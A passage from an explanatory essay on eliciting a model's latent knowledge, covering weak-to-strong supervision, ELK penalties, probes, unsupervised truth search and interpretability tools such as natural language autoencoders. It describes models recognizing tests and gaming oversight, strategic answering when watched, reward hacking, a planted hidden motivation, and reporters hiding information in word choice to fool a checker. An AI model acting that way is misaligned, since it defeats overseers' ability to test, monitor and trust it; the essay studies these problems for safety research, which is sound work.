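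A model can also recognize a test without changing its answer because of it. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for any reasoning about how graders or monitors will treat the model's work, and "oversight gaming" for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. A monitor judges whether the model has done this by reading its reasoning, but that can't establish what caused the action. Awareness of a test can make behaviour look worse as well as better. The UK AI Security Institute saw Astra attack external software projects in a simulation, but could not tell how much the model's suspicion that nothing was real had influenced its behaviour.

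### Does this matter for today's students?

One objection is that the students in weak-to-strong experiments are nothing like Astra. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned base models to give yes-or-no answers, and the student in Anthropic's 2026 study was a base model with four billion parameters. The structure of the labels, the length of training and what the students learned in pretraining can explain their gains and copied mistakes without any strategy. There is also some evidence against strategy in more capable models. Shapira and colleagues found that frontier models' answers changed little depending on whether the models thought the user or only a private grader would see them.

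This is a good reason to set strategy aside when interpreting existing results. For these students, the serious alternatives are still a direct translator and a simulator of a better judge. But the reason rests on an assumption about base models, so it gives little support for expecting the same of future students. The models that developers most need to supervise may have gone through long reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and the assumption doesn't cover what that training adds. OpenAI saw a slight increase in Astra's reasoning about grading over the course of this training, though results differed between datasets.

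The order of training could therefore matter. Developers could apply weak supervision to a base model before teaching it to pursue goals, as Burns and colleagues envisage, or to a finished model. Wen and colleagues found no clear gain for Claude Sonnet 4, a finished model. Nothing suggests that it was holding back, but a finished model that did hold back could have a similar PGR.

Developers could look for strategic answering by asking a model the same questions with and without signs of a test. A model can easily recognize a benchmark question on its own, but developers could place the question inside a realistic task, much as OpenAI did with its staff's coding work. A direct translator or a human simulator would give the same answer both times, as long as its beliefs, including those about the overseer, stayed the same. A strategic model might answer differently if it suspected a test in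 only one of the two cases.

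## Can anything besides the student's answers tell the reporters apart?

A direct translator and a human simulator can reach the same answer by different computations. After Christiano and colleagues concluded that better training data could not exclude the simulator in the worst case, they looked for ways to penalize the kind of computation that only the simulator needs. Training would then minimize the usual loss plus this penalty. If the labels contain no errors, the two reporters have equal losses, and training should produce the one with the lower penalty.

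### Five penalties and their counterexamples

A human simulator must contain a whole model of a person's thinking, including how each concept depends on the others and how the person draws conclusions. A direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. Developers could widen this advantage by training a separate reporter to answer a single question. For example, a translator that only locates diamonds needs a few definitions, but a simulator still needs most of the person's understanding of the world.

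The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's size depends only on the person, while the translator's grows as the predictor's concepts become less like human ones. Suppose the predictor represents a room as physical fields and the question is how many people are in it. The translator must identify atoms from the fields, then molecules, then solid objects, and finally people. With enough of these layers, it becomes more complex than the simulator. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is unrealistic, but existing networks already look complicated enough inside to make translation difficult.

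A penalty on *computation time* may favor the translator, because the simulator must work through the person's reasoning to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. Size is again a problem, because looking things up among 10 trillion variables could take a long time. But the simulator's work may grow too, because it draws the best conclusions it can from the footage, and some of those inferences are extremely hard.

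That helps only if the training questions require hard inferences that the translator can avoid. An encrypted message in the footage would not help, since it would probably be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that a clever set of questions would give the translator a lasting advantage, and they consider this counterexample much more hopeful than their earlier ones.

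The next penalty depends on when the predictor computes the variables that a reporter uses. The predictor computes the footage last, and the simulator needs it because it reasons from what a viewer would see. The translator can use earlier variables. Suppose a robber puts up a false screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and long afterwards the screen rips. The translator can answer "gone" once the predictor has worked out the theft, but the simulator can't until the predictor has worked out the rip, because a viewer wouldn't know before then. Developers could penalize each reporter for all the computation behind the variables it reads, plus its own computation. Including its own computation keeps it from lowering the penalty by redoing the predictor's work.

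This fails when the viewer's belief is settled before the facts are. A very competent robber might first rig the camera to show a safe diamond forever, then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, viewers are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the robber is not yet certain to take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so would finish before the translator and give the wrong answer.

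A translator is also specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would produce gibberish with a predictor that stored its information differently. The simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it works with many predictors. The fourth proposal therefore penalizes a reporter according to how many different predictors it works with.

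A simulator could evade this penalty by memorizing its own predictor and giving nonsensical answers whenever it encounters another. Memorizing the predictor would make the simulator more complex, but not by much if the predictor is simple to describe. For example, a predictor that simulates physics could follow a few laws, which would make it easy to memorize, and still contain so many atoms that translation would take a lot of computation.

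The last penalty is for inconsistency between answers to different inputs. Two robberies might be nearly identical except that the tampering is obvious on camera in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that one is probably describing what viewers can detect. To avoid detection, a simulator would have to give consistent answers across a vast number of situations, since the developers could compare any of them. Answering honestly might then take the least computation.

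The simulator might also learn to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some consistent false story always exists, because if consistency were enough to find the truth, people would not also need a preference for simple explanations. The computation needed to find such a story depends mostly on how people think, so it could be less than the computation needed to translate a sufficiently complicated predictor. They call this argument "very far from watertight", so consistency, perhaps combined with a limit on computation, remains the most promising of the five approaches.

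Each penalty makes the simulator's task harder in some cases, but all five are difficult to apply to a weak-to-strong student. They assume that the reporter is attached to a fixed predictor, so developers can measure it separately. In the main 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, training changed the whole network, and nobody could identify which part was the reporter.

### Simulators in disguise

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to propose other solutions. It received 197 submissions and paid out $274,000 in prizes. *ELK prize results* describes the main ideas. The center found new tricks in several submissions, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

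Some proposals aim to identify the simulator by its resemblance to human reasoning. A reporter that predicts what a viewer would believe should contain computations that also help predict other things about people, such as how unsure they are. Developers could train a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activity and penalize the reporter if the second model succeeds.

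The objection is that a simulator can be disguised. Programmers can obfuscate software, rewriting it so that it behaves the same but its parts are useless for anything else. Training could likewise find a scrambled simulator whose activity doesn't help the second model. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, a scrambled simulator is still simpler and faster than a translator, so penalizing complexity and time would not remove it.

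This objection is strongest when developers train against the check, because training then favours any reporter that evades it. If they only inspected the finished reporter, nothing would specifically push training towards a scrambled one. An ordinary simulator might then be easy to recognize, but the developers would still need a way to get a better reporter after rejecting it.

Other submissions reward behaviour that seems to require knowledge of the real room. In one, the developers compare vaults that look the same on camera, some of which have lost their diamond. The proposal rewards answers that vary between the vaults, because the translator's do and the simulator's don't. But a simulator can vary its answers without making them more accurate, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a viewer would consider possible.

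A subtler proposal is to require *continuity*: developers could penalize a reporter whose answers jump between situations in which the predictor's internal states are close. Suppose a robber puts up a false screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. Hardly anything in the room differs between the ninth and tenth attempts, but a simulator's answer jumps from "gone" to "safe". The penalty assumes that close states represent similar situations. If the predictor's internal state describes the situation in sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes the situation described, so the honest reporter's answer should jump.

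### What a probe finds inside a weak-to-strong student

OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong experiments include one measurement that uses more than the student's answers. On a subset of the language tasks, the researchers trained linear probes on the network's final-layer activations. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations, so it can do very little computation of its own.

| What the researchers trained on correct labels | Average accuracy |
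|---|---|
| A probe on the pretrained model | 72% |
| A probe on a student that had first trained on weak labels | 78% |
| The whole strong model | 82% |

Training on weak labels thus closed 60% of the accuracy gap between the probe on the pretrained model and the fully trained model. Although the labels contained many errors, training on them changed the student's activations so that a simple weighted sum could extract the *right* answers more accurately. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers after the same weak training, so the activations contained information about the right answers that the student's answers did not fully use.

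We would expect this pattern if the student had learned to repeat some of its supervisor's mistakes while retaining the information it needed to avoid them. But the pattern doesn't show that the student held the right belief and withheld it. Suppose the weak labels were too positive for film reviews that mention a certain actor, and the student learned this bias. A probe trained on correct labels could take the student's rating and lower it whenever the actor's name appeared. The probe would then be more accurate than the student, even if the student had never computed the corrected rating.

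The probe also needs labels, and what it learns depends on who wrote them. If careful annotators wrote them, a direction in the activations that represents "a careful annotator would say yes" fits at least as well as one that represents "yes is true". In the earlier invented example, the annotators were wrong on 40 of 1,000 questions, and a simulator could predict 35 of those mistakes. If the student's activations contained both directions, the annotators' direction would match the labels more often, and a well-fitted probe would use it. Adding a probe only moves the choice between the reporters from the student to the probe, and the same labels don't settle it there either.

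### Searching for truth without labels

One way to avoid the problem is to search the activations without labels. Mallen and colleagues did this in their quirky models, using contrast-consistent search. Collin Burns and three colleagues introduced that method in the 2022 paper *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, before Burns led the weak-to-strong experiments.

The method turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one answered "yes" and the other "no", and records the model's activations for both. It first subtracts the average activation for each of the two groups, so that the search doesn't simply find the word "yes". It then looks for a probe that turns an activation into a probability, p, and minimizes

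L = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

averaged over all the questions. If the probe gives the "yes" text 0.9 and the "no" text 0.2, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.04. The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, which would be perfectly consistent and useless.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. They also stayed accurate when the prompt was designed to elicit wrong answers. This was encouraging evidence that a model can contain an answer it doesn't give, and that researchers can find it without training the probe on people's answers.

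The loss does not measure truth, however. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give the "yes" text a probability of 1 and the "no" text 0 whenever Alice thinks the answer is yes, and do the reverse otherwise. The probabilities would always add up to one and always be extreme, so both terms of the loss would be zero, however often Alice is wrong.

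The property the search finds then depends on what is prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding a character's opinion to the prompt, and the unsupervised methods often learned to predict that opinion. Even an irrelevant word added to the text could determine what the search found. The researchers expect future unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty separating a model's knowledge from a simulated character's.

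This criticism nearly rules out using consistency alone to distinguish the two reporters, since a careful annotator's opinions are about as consistent as the truth. But searching for consistent directions still narrows the candidates. If only a handful remained, a few questions that annotators are known to get wrong might be enough to choose between them.

### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only what its designers chose to look for. Newer tools describe in text what a model represents at a given moment, and the description could include things nobody thought to look for. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents one such tool, which uses three copies of the same language model. Researchers freeze one copy and record its activations. They train another, the verbalizer, to turn an activation into a passage of text, and a third, the reconstructor, to turn that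 text back into an activation. They score the result by how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original.

Nobody grades the text itself, whereas the reporter in the SmartVault learns from answers that people consider correct. A description would therefore gain nothing by agreeing with the overseers' beliefs unless that also helped the reconstructor. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations either, but they found that the explanations became more informative during training on all three Claude models they tested.

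The tool has produced findings that the models' answers alone would not have revealed. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the explanations indicated that Claude recognized an evaluation on 26% of problems. In a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, although Claude never mentioned an evaluation in writing. In real conversations it was below 1%. A difference that large shows that the explanations track something about the situation, but not quite that Claude believed it was being tested. Benchmark problems look different from real conversations, and a verbalizer could describe that difference as suspicion.

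An experiment with a planted secret is better evidence, because Anthropic's researchers knew the right answer and had trained the tool only on generic data. They had given a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden motivation through training, which produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An AI auditor then had to identify the motivation without seeing the data that had caused it. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

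Explanations can also be wrong. In one example, the explanation refers to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not occur in the conversation. Anyone can catch that mistake by reading the conversation, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic advises reading explanations for recurring themes and confirming them by independent methods. The tool also writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, which makes it impractical for large-scale monitoring while a model is training.

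Other recent tools leave less room for invention because they don't write prose. The Jacobian lens estimates which words an internal state would lead towards. It uses Jacobians, which measure how a small change at one point in a network affects a later point. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve the lens by grouping similar activations and discarding groups that give poor readings. Their version more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they call the result preliminary. But a list of words such as "diamond" and "gone" doesn't show whose belief it reflects, because the same words could come from the model's conclusion about the room or from its prediction of what a viewer will conclude.

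Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, and probes that can detect the signal in real time. A signal that reliably accompanies cheating is enough for monitoring. Showing that models *know* they are cheating, as the title claims, takes more than a correlation, because the signal might track the circumstances in which cheating tends to occur.

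Developers increasingly need tools of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations.

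### What would show that such a tool translates?

A verbalizer is itself a trained reporter, and its weaknesses were foreseen during the 2022 prize. Several entrants proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers helped a second AI, usually one that had to guess the predictor's activations. A natural language autoencoder works in essentially this way. The Alignment Research Center objected that a reporter could hide information in its choice of words, or in made-up answers to questions on which people have no firm view, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The second AI could learn the code, and the text would score well without meaning what it seems to mean. An invented white jacket could carry information in this way, although it may just be an error.

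Another, more ordinary risk is that the verbalizer, which starts as a copy of a language model, will tend to guess what a scene of that kind usually contains. In the SmartVault, "a diamond sits on a pedestal in a quiet room" would describe most of what the predictor represents after a perfect swap. The fact that the diamond is a fake might take up only a small part of the activation, in which case omitting it would barely lower the score, even though it could be what the owners most need to know.

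Several tests could distinguish translation from a plausible guess. Researchers could check for a hidden code by having another model reword each explanation without changing its meaning. If the reconstruction became much worse, the information was in the wording rather than the meaning. They could check for guesswork by teaching a relevant fact to only one of two copies of a model, then giving both the same conversation. A tool that guesses from the conversation would describe both copies alike, while a translator would mention the fact only for the copy that had learned it. Anthropic's experiment with the hidden motivation is fairly close to this second test.

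Changing the model's internal state would be even more convincing. In a prize-winning entry, Abram Demski proposed making the smallest change to a predictor's state that changes the reporter's answer, then rerunning the rest of the computation. Suppose an edit changes the answer from "safe" to "gone". If the reporter is a translator, the predictor should now predict the effects of a missing diamond, such as a lighter pedestal. If the reporter is a simulator, the edit might change only the picture on the screen. With an autoencoder, researchers could alter a sentence in the explanation, reconstruct the activation from the altered explanation, and put that activation back into the model to see whether its behaviour changes to match.

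These tests are informative about a weak-to-strong student when they use questions that careful annotators get wrong. Suppose a student gives the annotators' wrong answer. A tool that has passed the tests finds that the student represents both the right answer and the fact that annotators would reject it. If changing the representation of the annotators' judgment changes the student's answer, and changing the representation of the right answer doesn't, the student is simulating the annotators. If the tool doesn't find a representation of the right answer, the student may be mistaken, or the tool may have missed the representation.
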